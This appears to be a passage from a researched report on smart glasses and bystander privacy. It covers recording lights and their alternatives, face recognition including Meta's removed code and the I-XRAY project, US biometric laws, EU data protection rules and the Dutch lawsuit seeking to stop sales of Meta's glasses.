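| Radio signal to phones | Frequent alerts and a risk of tracking wearers | Anyone without a phone that can receive it |
| Automatic blurring | Computing power and blurred photos of friends | Anyone recognizable by voice, body or surroundings |
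| Physical shutter | A bulkier frame and an extra step before filming | Anyone too far away to see it |

A brighter light would be the simplest change. The webcam experiment suggests that a more prominent signal could make a big difference, although 41% of the people working on paper still missed the larger warning. A red or flashing light might also be easier to understand. HateAid's *Big Brother is watching* calls for makers to mark the cameras in color, which would identify the glasses even when the light is off. The color wouldn't show whether the camera was recording, though, and the glasses would no longer have the ordinary look that some buyers want.

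Sound can reach people who are looking away. RMIT University's *The dark side of smartglasses and public surveillance* points to early camera phones, whose shutter sound users couldn't turn off. A click suits a single photo but not a long video, because anyone who arrives after the click doesn't hear it. Repeating the sound would solve that but would probably be very annoying for the wearer. The sound also has to be loud enough, since people in conversation sometimes missed the chime on Apple's Live Rewind. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) looks at signals that work through more than one sense, for people whose situation keeps them from noticing a light.

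Basic phone alerts already exist. Nearby Glasses, a free Android app developed by Munich sociologist Yves Jeanrenaud, scans for Bluetooth identifiers of brands associated with smart eyewear. According to VICE, it works at up to about 30 to 50 feet in the open and less indoors, and doesn't identify the wearer. In a dense crowd, several hundred people could be within 50 feet, an area of about 730 square meters. The app also doesn't detect whether the glasses are recording.

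Makers could warn bystanders better by having the glasses broadcast a signal only while they record. According to CNIL, an international group of privacy regulators called the Berlin Group has suggested broadcast signals for devices too small for a useful light. The identifier each pair sends would have to change at random, because shops or stalkers could use a fixed one to track the wearer. Bystanders would still need a compatible phone and the willingness to check it.

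Unlike a recording light, automatic blurring can protect people who never notice the glasses. *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* (2026) presents SITARA, a prototype that blurs people at the moment of capture, can replace their faces with synthetic ones, and restores the originals only with consent. Strangers who do nothing stay blurred, which is the right default for people who don't know they are being recorded. The prototype runs on hardware based on the Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer, so it doesn't show that ordinary glasses could do the same without draining the battery. The wearer would also need a practical way to get consent from everyone in a group photo.

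*Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* describes a study by Koelle and colleagues in which participants strongly preferred physical camera shutters to lights because they could see that something was blocking the lens. A closed shutter is good evidence that the camera can't capture images, whereas an unlit light could be broken or disabled. CNIL notes that Canada's privacy commissioner advises consumers to favor devices with slide covers or physical mute buttons. But an open shutter doesn't show whether the camera is recording, and wearers who want the assistant ready at any moment would probably leave the shutter open.

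### Microphones out of sight

A camera light faces the same way as the lens, so most people in the picture have some chance of seeing it. Microphones also pick up people behind the wearer or around a corner, who are unlikely to see the light. Rijo reports that the EDPB has warned about glasses that record background conversations the wearer isn't part of. People are also unlikely to see a light on a wristband under a sleeve. In Cox's test, an Apple Watch captured parts of a phone call from another room, where a light on the watch would not have warned the person on the phone.

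Limiting what the microphone picks up may work better than a signal. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes a device that uses vibrations from the wearer's speech to switch its microphone on and off, and that has a visible indicator. Its developers tested it on 12 people and showed videos of it to 150 others to see whether they found it acceptable. Such a microphone would have missed most of what the café customers said while Cox sat typing in silence.

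It could still record someone who talks at the same time as the wearer, and it has to touch a part of the body that vibrates during speech. It would also miss most of what other people say in reply, so it would work for giving commands to an assistant but not for taking notes on meetings, which is a main selling point of Bee and Siri Recap.

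## Face recognition on smart glasses

A recording light can show bystanders that a camera is on, but not whether software is identifying them. Face recognition could give a wearer a stranger's name and whatever is online under that name. Two students did this with a pair of Ray-Ban Metas in 2024. Meta has since built much of its own system and then removed it from its app. There is no sign that it had released such a feature for its glasses by early December 2026.

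### From a face to a name

The software detects any faces in the picture, crops them, and converts each crop into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for pictures of the same person and different for pictures of different people. Unreleased code in Meta's app contained one AI model for each of the three steps, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026). EFF examined the same code and found that each template consisted of 2,048 numbers.

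Next, the software compares the new template with every template in a database and scores how similar each one is. If the best score is above a set level, called the match threshold, the wearer sees the name stored with that template. With a higher threshold, the software shows fewer wrong names but fails to recognize more people who are in the database.

How often a wearer sees a wrong name depends heavily on the size of the database. Suppose a wearer passes 1,000 strangers in a day, none of whom are in the database. The false match rate is the chance that the software mistakes a stranger for one particular person in the database. The rates below are assumptions, not measurements of any product, and the calculation treats each comparison as independent.

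| People in the database | False match rate | Strangers given a wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| 200 contacts | 1 in 100,000 | about 2 |
| 200 contacts | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.2, or one every five days |
| 1 million public accounts | 1 in 100,000 | nearly all 1,000 |
| 1 million public accounts | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 630 |

If smart glasses check 1,000 strangers against the wearer's 200 contacts, they make 200,000 comparisons, so an error rate of 1 in 100,000 produces two wrong names. If the wearer also meets five of those contacts that day and the software recognizes four, two of the six names it shows are wrong. The share of wrong names is high despite the low error rate because the wearer passes 200 times as many strangers as contacts.

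A company could narrow a large database by location or mutual friends, which would greatly reduce errors. Blurred pictures and family resemblance would increase them. Mistaking a stranger for a colleague is embarrassing, but a false match from a large public database could attach someone else's criminal record to a person on a train.

### I-XRAY

In 2024 the Harvard students AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, who later founded the smart glasses startup Halo, released a video of a project called I-XRAY. WBUR (2025) reports that Kashif Hoda was boarding a train at Harvard Square when a young man said he recognized him and mentioned his work. The doors closed before Hoda could ask how the man knew him. He found out a month later, when the video went viral.

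I-XRAY could return a person's name, occupation, home address and part of their social security number in under a minute, according to Next Reality's *When Your Glasses Start Thinking (and You Can't Turn Them Off)*. The glasses supplied only the person's picture. PimEyes, a commercial face search engine, found other pictures of the same person online, and the personal details came from elsewhere on the web.

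The viral video shows that the method sometimes worked on people without their knowledge, but it is poor evidence of how reliably it worked, since its makers chose which attempts to show. Meta responded by pointing to the recording light, but Hoda could not have known from the light that someone was looking him up.

Someone could also identify a stranger from a phone photo, so the glasses mainly made this less conspicuous. Meta therefore can't prevent this use by leaving face recognition out of its own software. But I-XRAY took two capable students to build, while a built-in feature would take no skill to use.

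### What Meta has planned, built and said

Meta considered face recognition for its first glasses in 2021 but dropped it over technical problems and ethical concerns, according to Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from February. Also in 2021, Meta shut down the Facebook system that recognized people in photos. The report revealed that Meta now planned to add face recognition to its glasses, possibly in 2026, and called the feature Name Tag internally.

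An internal Meta document from May 2025 proposed releasing face recognition during a "dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to attack it would be busy with other concerns. Meta told the Times that it was "still thinking through options". The same month, a Los Angeles judge ordered members of Meta's team to take off their Ray-Ban Metas during a trial and delete any face recognition of the jury, according to Biometric Update's *FTC asked to investigate Meta facial recognition smart glasses plan*. Face recognition was not available to customers, but a judge could not tell by looking at a Meta employee's glasses what they could do.

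In March, Senators Markey, Merkley and Wyden demanded information about Meta's plans for face recognition on its smart glasses (EPIC, *Senators Demand Answers on Meta’s Plans for Facial Recognition ‘Smart’ Glasses*, 2026). On 4 June, WIRED revealed that Meta had already put much of the system into the Meta AI app, which was on more than 50 million phones. According to Horne's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026), Meta had added core components as early as January, but the feature did not appear to be switched on.

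Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that "the feature does not exist", which was true only in that customers couldn't use it. According to EFF, a researcher added a face to the app's database through a debugging connection, and the glasses then detected that person. The Next Web reported that the code also cropped and stored faces it failed to recognize. At four bytes per number, a face template takes up about 8 kB, so a phone could store 1,000 new faces a day for a year in 3 GB.

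An update on 5 June removed nearly all of the code. Stone then called the feature "purely exploratory". Meta did not explain the removal and, according to EFF, refused to say whether the system would return. The timing strongly suggests, but does not prove, that publicity caused the removal.

A month later, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, confirmed in an interview that Meta was exploring a way to identify people the wearer has already met. Social Media Today's *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (2026) reports that he had called WIRED's report "incredibly misleading". He said the phone would store the names in encrypted form and that the feature wouldn't identify strangers. The interview appears to be Meta's latest detailed statement.

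| Feature | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Photos, video and questions to Meta AI about the view | On sale |
| Face recognition code in the Meta AI app | Present from January to June 2026, never offered to customers |
| Naming people the wearer has met and saved | Confirmed by Meta as an idea, with no known release |
| Naming contacts on Meta's platforms or people with public Instagram accounts | Options that insiders described to the Times |
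| All-day "super sensing" that recognizes colleagues | Reportedly in development |
| Looking up anyone at all | Not planned, according to the Times' sources |

Glasses that could name anyone with a public Instagram account would be able to name almost anyone, at least among young adults in many cities. The difference between Bosworth's description and the options in the Times report therefore matters far more than whether Meta calls either one face recognition.

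Meta's internal checks offer limited reassurance. Meta agreed in a 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission to review every new product for privacy risks, but it relaxed that process in January 2025. According to the Oman Observer reprint, a director of risk review told staff that the changes would "push the bounds" of the settlement.

### Illinois and Texas

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers scans of "face geometry". Before taking such a scan, a company must tell people in writing what it is collecting and why, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. The law also applies to individuals, so a person wearing smart glasses could be sued.

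The 2009 Texas law requires notice and consent before anyone captures face geometry for a commercial purpose. Consent needn't be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. A wearer who only wants to remember names at a party probably has no commercial purpose, but Meta, which sells the glasses, probably does.

These laws have cost Meta about $2 billion in settlements over Facebook's old tagging system. In a December 2023 Semafor interview, *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth on the generative AI craze*, Bosworth blamed them for holding back face recognition on the glasses. He said that even if a friend agreed to be recognized, the laws "prevent me from even doing the scan" that checks whether a face belongs to someone who has agreed.

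His reading of the Illinois law is now less certain. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California heard the case of a man without a Facebook account whose friends had uploaded photos of him. Facebook had turned the man's face into numbers, found no match and discarded them. The court held that these numbers could not identify him, so the law didn't cover them. Meta could use this ruling to defend a scan that immediately deletes strangers' face data. The ruling would be a much weaker defense of the code that WIRED found, because that code kept unrecognized faces. It also doesn't bind courts in Illinois.

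On 4 September 2026, two parents and their children filed a proposed class action against Meta in the federal court in Chicago, according to their law firm, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026). They allege that Meta used photos from Facebook and Instagram to develop face recognition without consent. Kimery (2026), in *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*, reports that the plaintiffs say the system was intended for the glasses. The complaint also covers pictures of people with no Meta account, according to Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026). The allegations are unproven, but Meta could have broken the law while training the model even if the finished glasses only ever named friends who had consented.

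### What EU law covers

The GDPR generally prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone, with limited exceptions. Explicit consent is the most realistic exception for a consumer product. A wearer who keeps a purely private list may fall under the household exemption, but Meta would not.

The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video cameras discuss a hotel that uses face recognition to alert its manager when a VIP arrives. Although the VIPs have all consented, the EDPB considers the system unlawful unless every other guest it scans has consented too, because the system has to make a template of each face to find the VIPs. Glasses that look for a few friends in a crowd would make templates of strangers' faces in much the same way. In its October 2026 statement, the EDPB said that using smart glasses with face or voice recognition "poses a high risk" to people's rights in public spaces.

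The EU AI Act's ban on live face recognition in public spaces applies only to law enforcement. The Act also exempts individuals from the duties of AI users when they act for purely personal, non-professional reasons. Someone who uses smart glasses to identify strangers on a tram out of curiosity would therefore probably not break the Act, though they might break other laws.

The Act matters more for companies. It bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, which could affect the kind of search engine that I-XRAY relied on. It also classes systems that identify people at a distance, without their active involvement, as high-risk, so their makers must manage risks and document accuracy, among other duties. In 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties until December 2027 at the latest, as part of a package of changes to the AI rules.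 The Council gave the package its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a common EU position on smart glasses and named face recognition among the risks. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said at a meeting of EU ministers in the week of 30 November that the glasses' possible benefits for medicine and disabled people don't exempt them from EU law and fundamental rights, Soares reports. She agreed that safeguards were necessary but expressed confidence in the existing rules.

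That confidence is reasonable for a feature Meta itself offers, since the GDPR applies to Meta whatever the wearer's reasons. It is harder to justify when a wearer combines ordinary glasses with someone else's search engine. Norway is considering stricter regulation, which its digitalization minister, Karianne Tung, said could mean banning features that recognize other people's faces in public, according to CTV News' *Norway to crack down on use of smart glasses*.

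### Would a list of consenting friends be enough?

A blind person often has to wait for others to speak or introduce themselves, and may not know that a friend has come into the room. Bosworth said that blind people's most common request to Meta was for help knowing "who's in the room with me?" He also described a veterans' group whose members had brain injuries and wanted help remembering who they were talking to. People with prosopagnosia, who can't recognize faces, have a similar need.

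Meta has a commercial interest in emphasizing blind and low-vision users, but people outside the company also see a benefit for them. Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, told the Times that he would support offering the glasses at the group's conference. Mike Buckley, who runs the accessibility company Be My Eyes, called the technology "so important and powerful" for people with little or no sight, though his company works with Meta.

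Glasses that recognized only contacts who had agreed to it would meet most of these people's needs, since none of them has to know the name of every stranger on the street. This limit would prevent the identification of strangers that made I-XRAY alarming. It would also keep the database small, so the glasses would give wrong names much less often.

But Bosworth's July 2026 version of the list would include anyone who introduced themselves to the wearer, or whom the wearer told the glasses to remember. Saying "I'm David" at a party isn't permission to store a template of your face. In 2023 Bosworth described asking the other person first, but complained that this was a "very high friction consent flow". Asking gives David a chance to refuse. He would also need a way to change his mind later, which is difficult if the only copy of the list is on someone else's phone.

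Even if everyone on the list had given permission, the glasses would have to make a template of each stranger's face to check it against the list. If a wearer passed 1,000 strangers and five friends, more than 99% of the people scanned would not have consented. If the phone deletes each template within a second and nobody learns anything from it, the harm to any one stranger is close to zero. A sighted friend also scans a room for familiar faces. But strangers would have to trust Meta to delete the templates, and Meta's unreleased code stored unrecognized faces. A later update could also add more names to the list.

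Meta could scan fewer faces by running face recognition only when the wearer asks who is there, instead of all day. That would suit a blind person entering a room, but not the "super sensing" glasses, which would need to recognize a colleague unprompted. Alternatively, friends' phones could broadcast a signal that only chosen contacts can read, so the glasses could announce who is nearby without scanning faces. This wouldn't tell the wearer which person is which, and it would fail when a friend had left their phone at home, so some blind people would still be better off with a camera.

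## What EU data protection law asks of makers and wearers

The GDPR applies to smart glasses whenever they process information about an identifiable person. An ordinary video of someone's face usually qualifies, even without face recognition. On 13 October 2026 the EDPB, the board of the EU's national data protection regulators, adopted an eight-page statement on how the law applies to these devices. The board presents the statement as preliminary, and it doesn't bind or name any company, as Rijo noted. But the regulators who agreed on it also investigate complaints, and they can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

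The statement covers only glasses, but most of its reasoning comes from general GDPR rules and should also apply to a pendant or watch that picks up strangers' conversations.

### Who is responsible for a recording

The wearer, the maker and the AI provider can all be controllers. Under paragraph 11 of the statement, this depends on who makes the decisions in the particular case. A wearer who films a friend makes that decision alone. If the wearer then asks the assistant a question, the AI provider decides what happens to the image on its servers.

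Article 2 of the GDPR limits the household exemption to a "purely personal or household activity". In paragraph 13 the board gives two examples: sharing a photo or video only with a relative or friend, and using the glasses for personal translation in a private context. In paragraph 14 it says that the exemption must be read narrowly and that each case must be judged on its circumstances. Wearers lose the exemption if they post footage for an indefinite number of people or use the glasses for professional, official or political activities. An estate agent who films a flat for a client, for instance, has to comply with the GDPR.

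Makers and AI providers can't use the exemption even when their customer is exempt (paragraph 16). The board writes that makers and providers "should not rely on the users' actions" to meet their own duties, such as informing the other people who appear in the picture (paragraph 18).

Makers have often relied on wearers for this. Limitless required wearers to get consent from everyone they recorded, and Sunglass Hut's sheet makes users responsible for consent. But wearers can't fully inform anyone on a company's behalf. They can say that they are filming, but they usually don't know how long the company will keep an image or whether a contractor will look at it. A maker can still ask its customers to be considerate, and in paragraph 9 the board encourages wearers to tell people about the glasses.

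### One clip, four uses

If a wearer in Lyon films a street musician for 20 seconds with a dozen strangers in the frame, the legal position under EU data protection law depends on what happens to the clip next.

| Use of the clip | Controller | Household exemption | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wearer sends it to a sister | Nobody, as far as the wearer's own actions go | Applies under paragraph 13, though Hamburg's regulator would disagree | None for the wearer under the GDPR, but other laws apply (paragraph 15) |
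| The wearer posts it publicly | The wearer, possibly jointly with others | Does not apply (paragraph 14) | Have a legal basis, inform the people shown and answer their requests |
| The wearer asks an AI assistant to describe the scene | The AI provider, possibly jointly with others (paragraph 17) | May cover the wearer, never the provider (paragraph 16) | The provider needs a legal basis and must inform the strangers itself (paragraph 18) |
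| A company trains a model on it | The company | Never covers the company | Check that the new purpose is compatible (paragraph 19) and justify the training |

Sending the clip to a sister is the simplest case under paragraph 13, because only one relative receives it. Criminal law can still apply. In Germany, for example, it is a crime to record someone's private speech without permission. In September 2026 Paris prosecutors announced several investigations into the filming of women on the street without their consent, according to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026).

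Hamburg's regulator reads the exemption more strictly. In its view, wearers lose the exemption if they film uninvolved people or let Meta train on their recordings (Krempl, 2026, *Smart Glasses and the GDPR*). The EDPB's wording leaves some room for this reading. Paragraph 13 concerns who receives a video, but the EDPB's press release mentions a user who "records a video of family members or friends", which concerns who appears in it. The Lyon clip would qualify based on who receives it, but not based on who appears in it.

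*Ryneš* (2014), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, also gives the strict reading some support, and the board cites it for its narrow approach. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, installed a camera under his roof after attacks on his house. The camera also covered the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, and it recorded over old footage when the disk was full. The Court held that surveillance covering even part of a public space was not purely personal, although protecting a home could still justify it under data protection law.

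Paragraph 13 is the more sensible guide for short clips. A 20-second video of a musician is very different from the footage of a fixed camera that runs day and night. If filming any stranger ended the exemption, every tourist with a phone would need a legal basis for their holiday videos. But a device that records all day in streets and shops, overwriting old sound as it goes, is close to Ryneš's camera, so its wearer shouldn't rely on the exemption.

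Posting the clip on a public account clearly makes the wearer a controller. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer published web pages about her parish colleagues, including a mention of a foot injury. The Court held that publishing personal information online for an indefinite number of people was not part of private or family life. It took the same view in *Buivids* (2019), where a Latvian man had filmed police officers in their station and put the video on YouTube.

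*Buivids* also offers some wearers a defense. The Court accepted that special rules for journalism can cover someone who isn't a professional journalist, if the video's only purpose is to inform the public. Like *Ryneš* and *Lindqvist*, the judgment interpreted the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR also requires member states to provide exemptions for journalism where necessary. Such an exemption could help a wearer who films police misconduct, but probably not one who films a busker. An account with 40 approved followers is a harder case, since it isn't public but reaches more people than "a family member or a friend only".

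If the wearer asks an AI assistant to describe the square, the provider has to justify what it does with the strangers' images. The board gives nearly this example in paragraph 17. The wearer may still be exempt, although a busy square isn't obviously the "private context" of paragraph 13. The provider's use of an image should be easiest to justify if it deletes the image after using it for one answer, especially if the wearer is blind.

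Training a model on the clip adds a new purpose, and under the GDPR the company must decide whether it is compatible with the original one. The company has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, its relationship with the people recorded and how the new use could affect them. It has no relationship with the strangers in Lyon, and describing a square to one person is only loosely linked to improving a product for millions. The wearer can't give the strangers' consent to training either. If Hamburg's regulator is right, a wearer who leaves training switched on may become legally responsible for the recording, which few customers would expect.

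### Signals, default settings and training data

The board writes that current signals leave many people unaware that anyone is processing their data. According to SmarterArticles, the board calls for signals that are "visible in many lighting conditions". It also suggests shutter sounds, spoken commands, alerts for phone users who have opted in, and frames that are easier to tell from ordinary glasses. It says signals should be hard or impossible to disable, and the glasses shouldn't record while a signal is covered. In the statement's footnotes, the board adds that people with visual impairments may not see a light, and that others could mistake a white one for glare.

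Meta's protection against covering the light meets part of this standard, although one hobbyist charged $60 to bypass it by altering the hardware. Unaltered glasses also fall short, because the light on newer models can stay off while the assistant sends a stranger's picture to Meta.

The board does not consider a privacy notice sufficient for bystanders, because a maker has no way to contact them. A December 2025 Court of Justice ruling on body cameras worn by ticket inspectors on Stockholm's public transport makes this a bigger problem for makers. The Court held that such footage comes directly from the people in it, so the operator must inform them when it films. An exception for cases where informing people would take disproportionate effort applies only to data that a company obtains from another source.

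That exception does help companies that scrape the web. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, they might not have to inform each person individually. An AI provider could argue that its position is similar, because it gets the image from the wearer rather than from the stranger. Unlike the Stockholm operator, Meta doesn't employ the people wearing its cameras and only sells them the glasses. But Meta designed the camera and the light, so it has far more control over what strangers can notice than a company that copies old web pages.

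Article 25 of the GDPR requires that, by default, a product process only the data it needs for each specific purpose and that the company store the data no longer than that purpose requires. A company that needs an image to answer a question should therefore delete it afterwards unless it has a separate justification for keeping it. Krempl reports that Hamburg's regulator sees hardly any legal basis for everyday use of Meta's glasses in public until the company improves their design and default settings.

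Consent would be the most obvious justification for training, but the board thinks makers would struggle to get valid consent from people they have no relationship with. It also says that consent "obtained after collection, for example following the recording, would not be valid." A wearer who films first and asks later can delete the clip if the stranger objects, but the stranger's later agreement doesn't count as consent to the filming.

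The main alternative to consent is legitimate interest, which lets a company use personal data if it passes a three-part test. The company must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The third part is called the balancing test.

Meta could easily pass the first part for the Lyon clip, since improving an assistant is a lawful aim. The second part is harder to pass. The scraping guidelines recommend that companies consider synthetic data, filter out what they don't need and, where feasible, anonymize or pseudonymize the rest. A company that could blur the strangers or pay volunteers to film similar scenes would have trouble explaining why it needed the strangers' faces.

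The board sees the balancing test as the biggest obstacle. It writes that because strangers get so little information, a company would find it "particularly difficult" to justify using their data for AI training or for commercial purposes beyond the service the wearer requested. People who don't know about a recording can't expect it to be used for training. Hamburg's regulator similarly found in September that Meta will usually lack a legal basis for such training, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026).

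Neither regulator has ruled out all training on such footage. A maker with much better signals, automatic blurring and short storage periods would have a stronger argument than Meta has now.

### The digital omnibus

The EU may soon change some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", which would amend several digital laws, including the GDPR. The GDPR changes are separate from the AI Act changes that the Council, where member states' governments vote on EU laws, approved in June 2026. According to the Austrian data protection authority's newsletter (DSB (2025)), a new Article 88c would confirm that developing or running an AI system can be a legitimate interest. The EDPB would also draw up one list of the kinds of processing that require a formal risk assessment.

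The Commission said the package would simplify the rules and save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The European AI Forum (2026), which advocates for AI startups, supports the package because companies currently lack a clear legal basis for AI training and face different assessment rules in each country. The Forum also complains that asking for consent creates paperwork "without commensurate privacy benefit". Small companies have a fair point about uncertainty, since they can't afford years of litigation over an unclear rule as easily as Meta can.

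But companies can already rely on legitimate interest for AI in some cases. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, pointed this out in their comments on the proposal and listed the AI provision among the "changes that need fine-tuning" (EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting*). In May 2025, a Cologne court accepted in summary proceedings that Meta had a legitimate interest in training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and refused to stop it. Meta had told those users about the training and given them a way to object, but it has done neither for people who walk past someone wearing its glasses.

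Soares reports that the governments' position of 21 October 2026 would also recognize legitimate interest for AI training, but drops the Commission's unconditional right to object and relies on the GDPR's existing Article 21 instead.

| Version | What the person has to do | When the company may continue |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | Object for reasons connected to their own situation | If it shows compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests |
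| Commission's proposal | Object, without giving a reason | Never, for that person's data |
| Council's position | Same as today | Same as today |

Kleanthi Sardeli, the noyb lawyer, told Soares that the Council's text would mean "allowing companies to continue training without obstacles." She is right that people would have less control than under the Commission's proposal, because they would have to justify their objections. But "without obstacles" is too strong, because people would keep their current right to object under Article 21. The company would have to prove that its reasons outweigh the objection, and the person could demand that it limit its use of the data while it checks whether they do.

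Removing one person's data from a finished model is difficult, which gives companies a practical reason to prefer the Council's version. It is also a good reason to let people object before training starts. According to *EU EDPB tightens IoT data collection clause*, a summary by the trade body IoT M2M Council, the EDPB wants an absolute right to object that people could use through automatic signals from their software. This could work well for the wearer of the glasses or someone browsing the web, but a pedestrian has no way to send such a signal to a stranger's glasses.

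Article 88c would settle whether AI development can be a legitimate interest, which is already the easiest part of the test for Meta to pass. To train on the Lyon clip, Meta would still have to show that it needed the strangers' faces and that their interests didn't outweigh its own. It could, however, cite the new article as evidence that lawmakers wanted regulators to be more generous. The Council and the European Parliament have to agree on a final text before the article becomes law.

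### When the bystander doesn't know who recorded them

A Commission spokesperson said that anyone making a recording must communicate it clearly and have a legal basis, except for personal or household use. A woman in the musician's audience who wanted the clip deleted might not know she had been filmed, which Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, HateAid's managing director, described to Soares as "the first hurdle." If the woman noticed the glasses, she would still have to find out who was wearing them. People have trouble enforcing their rights when they don't know who owns the device, noyb says, according to *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns*.

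The people who complained in the Court of Justice cases could identify who was responsible. Ryneš's camera was attached to his house, Lindqvist's colleagues could work out who had written about them, and Buivids posted his video on YouTube after filming in a police station. But someone wearing smart glasses in a crowd can leave before anyone learns their name, and may never publish the clip.

The woman could write to Meta if she recognized its glasses, but she couldn't say which account, if any, had sent her picture. Article 11 of the GDPR doesn't require a company to collect extra information just to identify the person making a request. She could offer a photo of herself for comparison, but that would give Meta a clearer picture of her face than any it might already have. Theresia Crone, an activist and law student, told Soares that people also find it very hard to prove that a company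 used their data for AI training.

Regulators can avoid some of these problems by investigating a maker without waiting for a complaint. They can demand internal records and order changes that affect every pair of glasses. Consumer and digital rights groups can sometimes go to court, as some did in Germany and the Netherlands in November 2026. In its letter of 22 October, *Covert surveillance through “smart” glasses must not become the norm in Europe*, BEUC, an umbrella group of consumer organizations, asked the Commission and the EDPB to assess the risks and strengthen safeguards.

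Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain also cited new forms of gender violence and gaps in the protection of bystanders in their call for a common EU position. National authorities have already responded differently. The Dutch data protection authority advised consumers in November to hold off buying camera glasses for general use, while Germany's Federal Network Agency saw no grounds for a ban.

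A common position would also help because one national regulator usually leads GDPR cases against a company that operates across the EU. Ireland's regulator leads for Meta, whose European headquarters are in Dublin, but Ireland is not among the five countries that made the call. Hamburg's regulator can take the glasses apart and publish what it finds, but it normally can't order Meta to change them for the whole EU.

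## Attempts to ban smart glasses from shops and public places

Bystanders usually turn to data protection law after someone has recorded them. A ban would prevent the recording by keeping the glasses out of shops or out of places where people least want a camera. In late 2026 campaigners and officials in the Netherlands were pursuing both kinds of ban. On 26 November three organizations asked an Amsterdam court to stop sales of Meta's glasses. A week earlier the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), had advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses.

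### The Amsterdam case

A man was caught using camera glasses to film women near the toilets at a Rotterdam festival, and several Dutch music venues then banned the devices. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming*, dates this to 2025. Darroch (2026), in *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses*, gives only the month, August.

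The Consumentenbond, the Dutch consumers' association, called for a Europe-wide ban on the glasses on 10 September 2026. Later that month, lawyers for two foundations wrote to Meta demanding that it stop selling them in the Netherlands. The foundations were Offlimits, which campaigns against online abuse and runs a helpline, and The Firewall, which publishes journalism critical of big technology companies. Meta did not reply by the deadline, and on 13 October all three organizations asked for a court date, according to Nieuws.nl's *Meta-bril voor de rechter* (2026). They brought two cases, with Meta and Ray-Ban's parent company EssilorLuxottica as defendants, according to The Firewall's *Weg met die vunzige 'gluurbril' van Meta*.

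Offlimits and The Firewall argue that Meta's glasses break Dutch criminal laws against filming people without their consent. They also consider it an offence for Meta to store such footage and train AI on it. Their main complaint is that the design hides a camera in an ordinary-looking frame. Offlimits' lawyer told the court that he had worn the glasses in the street and felt like a peeping Tom, but nobody had recognized him as one, according to a report by the broadcaster NOS, published in the Times of Suriname as *Rechter beslist over verbod op Meta-bril*. The organizations listed changing rooms, playgrounds, beaches and bathrooms as places where wearers could film in secret.

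Hart van Nederland's *Consumentenbond wil verbod op camerabril Meta* (2026) reports that the Consumentenbond's director, Sandra Molenaar, said all photos and videos from the glasses go to Meta. That claim goes too far. Meta says ordinary photos stay on the wearer's phone unless the wearer shares them or turns on cloud processing. The complaint about covert filming doesn't depend on this, since a video secretly filmed in a changing room violates the person's privacy even if it stays on the wearer's phone.

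The case is a *kort geding*, a fast procedure in which a Dutch judge can order temporary measures. The organizations want Meta to stop selling the glasses for as long as wearers can record covertly with them, according to Nieuws.nl's *Meta-bril voor rechter* (2026). Meta could hardly ever meet that condition if it is read literally, because any camera can film someone who is looking the other way. A judge who found the glasses unlawful could set a more specific condition, such as a camera that reliably shuts off when someone covers the recording light.

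### Meta's defences

Meta told the court that it designed and sells the glasses for hands-free photos, music, calls and questions to the assistant, not for secret recording. It also said it had taken steps to stop the camera working when the light is covered. The Consumentenbond had tested this after Meta's latest privacy update, on 2 September, and could still film with a sticker over the light, according to Joop's *Consumentenbond pleit voor verbod op camerabril Meta*. The Consumentenbond is a plaintiff, but anyone with the glasses and a sticker could check its result.

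Meta also argued that people can misuse any product. It said a ban would hurt the "vast majority" of customers, who bought the glasses for legitimate reasons, and would solve nothing because many other companies sell similar ones, according to Nieuws.nl's *Meta* (2026). The point about competitors is a good objection to an order that names only Meta's glasses, but a weaker reason to leave Meta alone, since a judge has to start with the companies someone has sued.

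Meta argued that misuse of its glasses is rare because Offlimits had received only a few reports about them in more than a year of sales in the Netherlands. But Dutch customers have bought only several thousand pairs, according to Darroch. Five complaints about 5,000 pairs, for example, would be one per thousand, which isn't obviously negligible for a product that can be used to film in toilets. Offlimits replied that many victims can't report being filmed because they don't know it happened.

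As evidence of large-scale misuse, Offlimits cited an article in the newspaper *De Telegraaf* about a Telegram group whose members had shared covert pictures of hundreds of Dutch women at beaches, festivals and supermarkets. The group shows that such pictures have an audience, but the NOS report doesn't give the number taken with Meta's glasses, and some people may have used phones. Neither side has a good estimate of how often wearers film people covertly.

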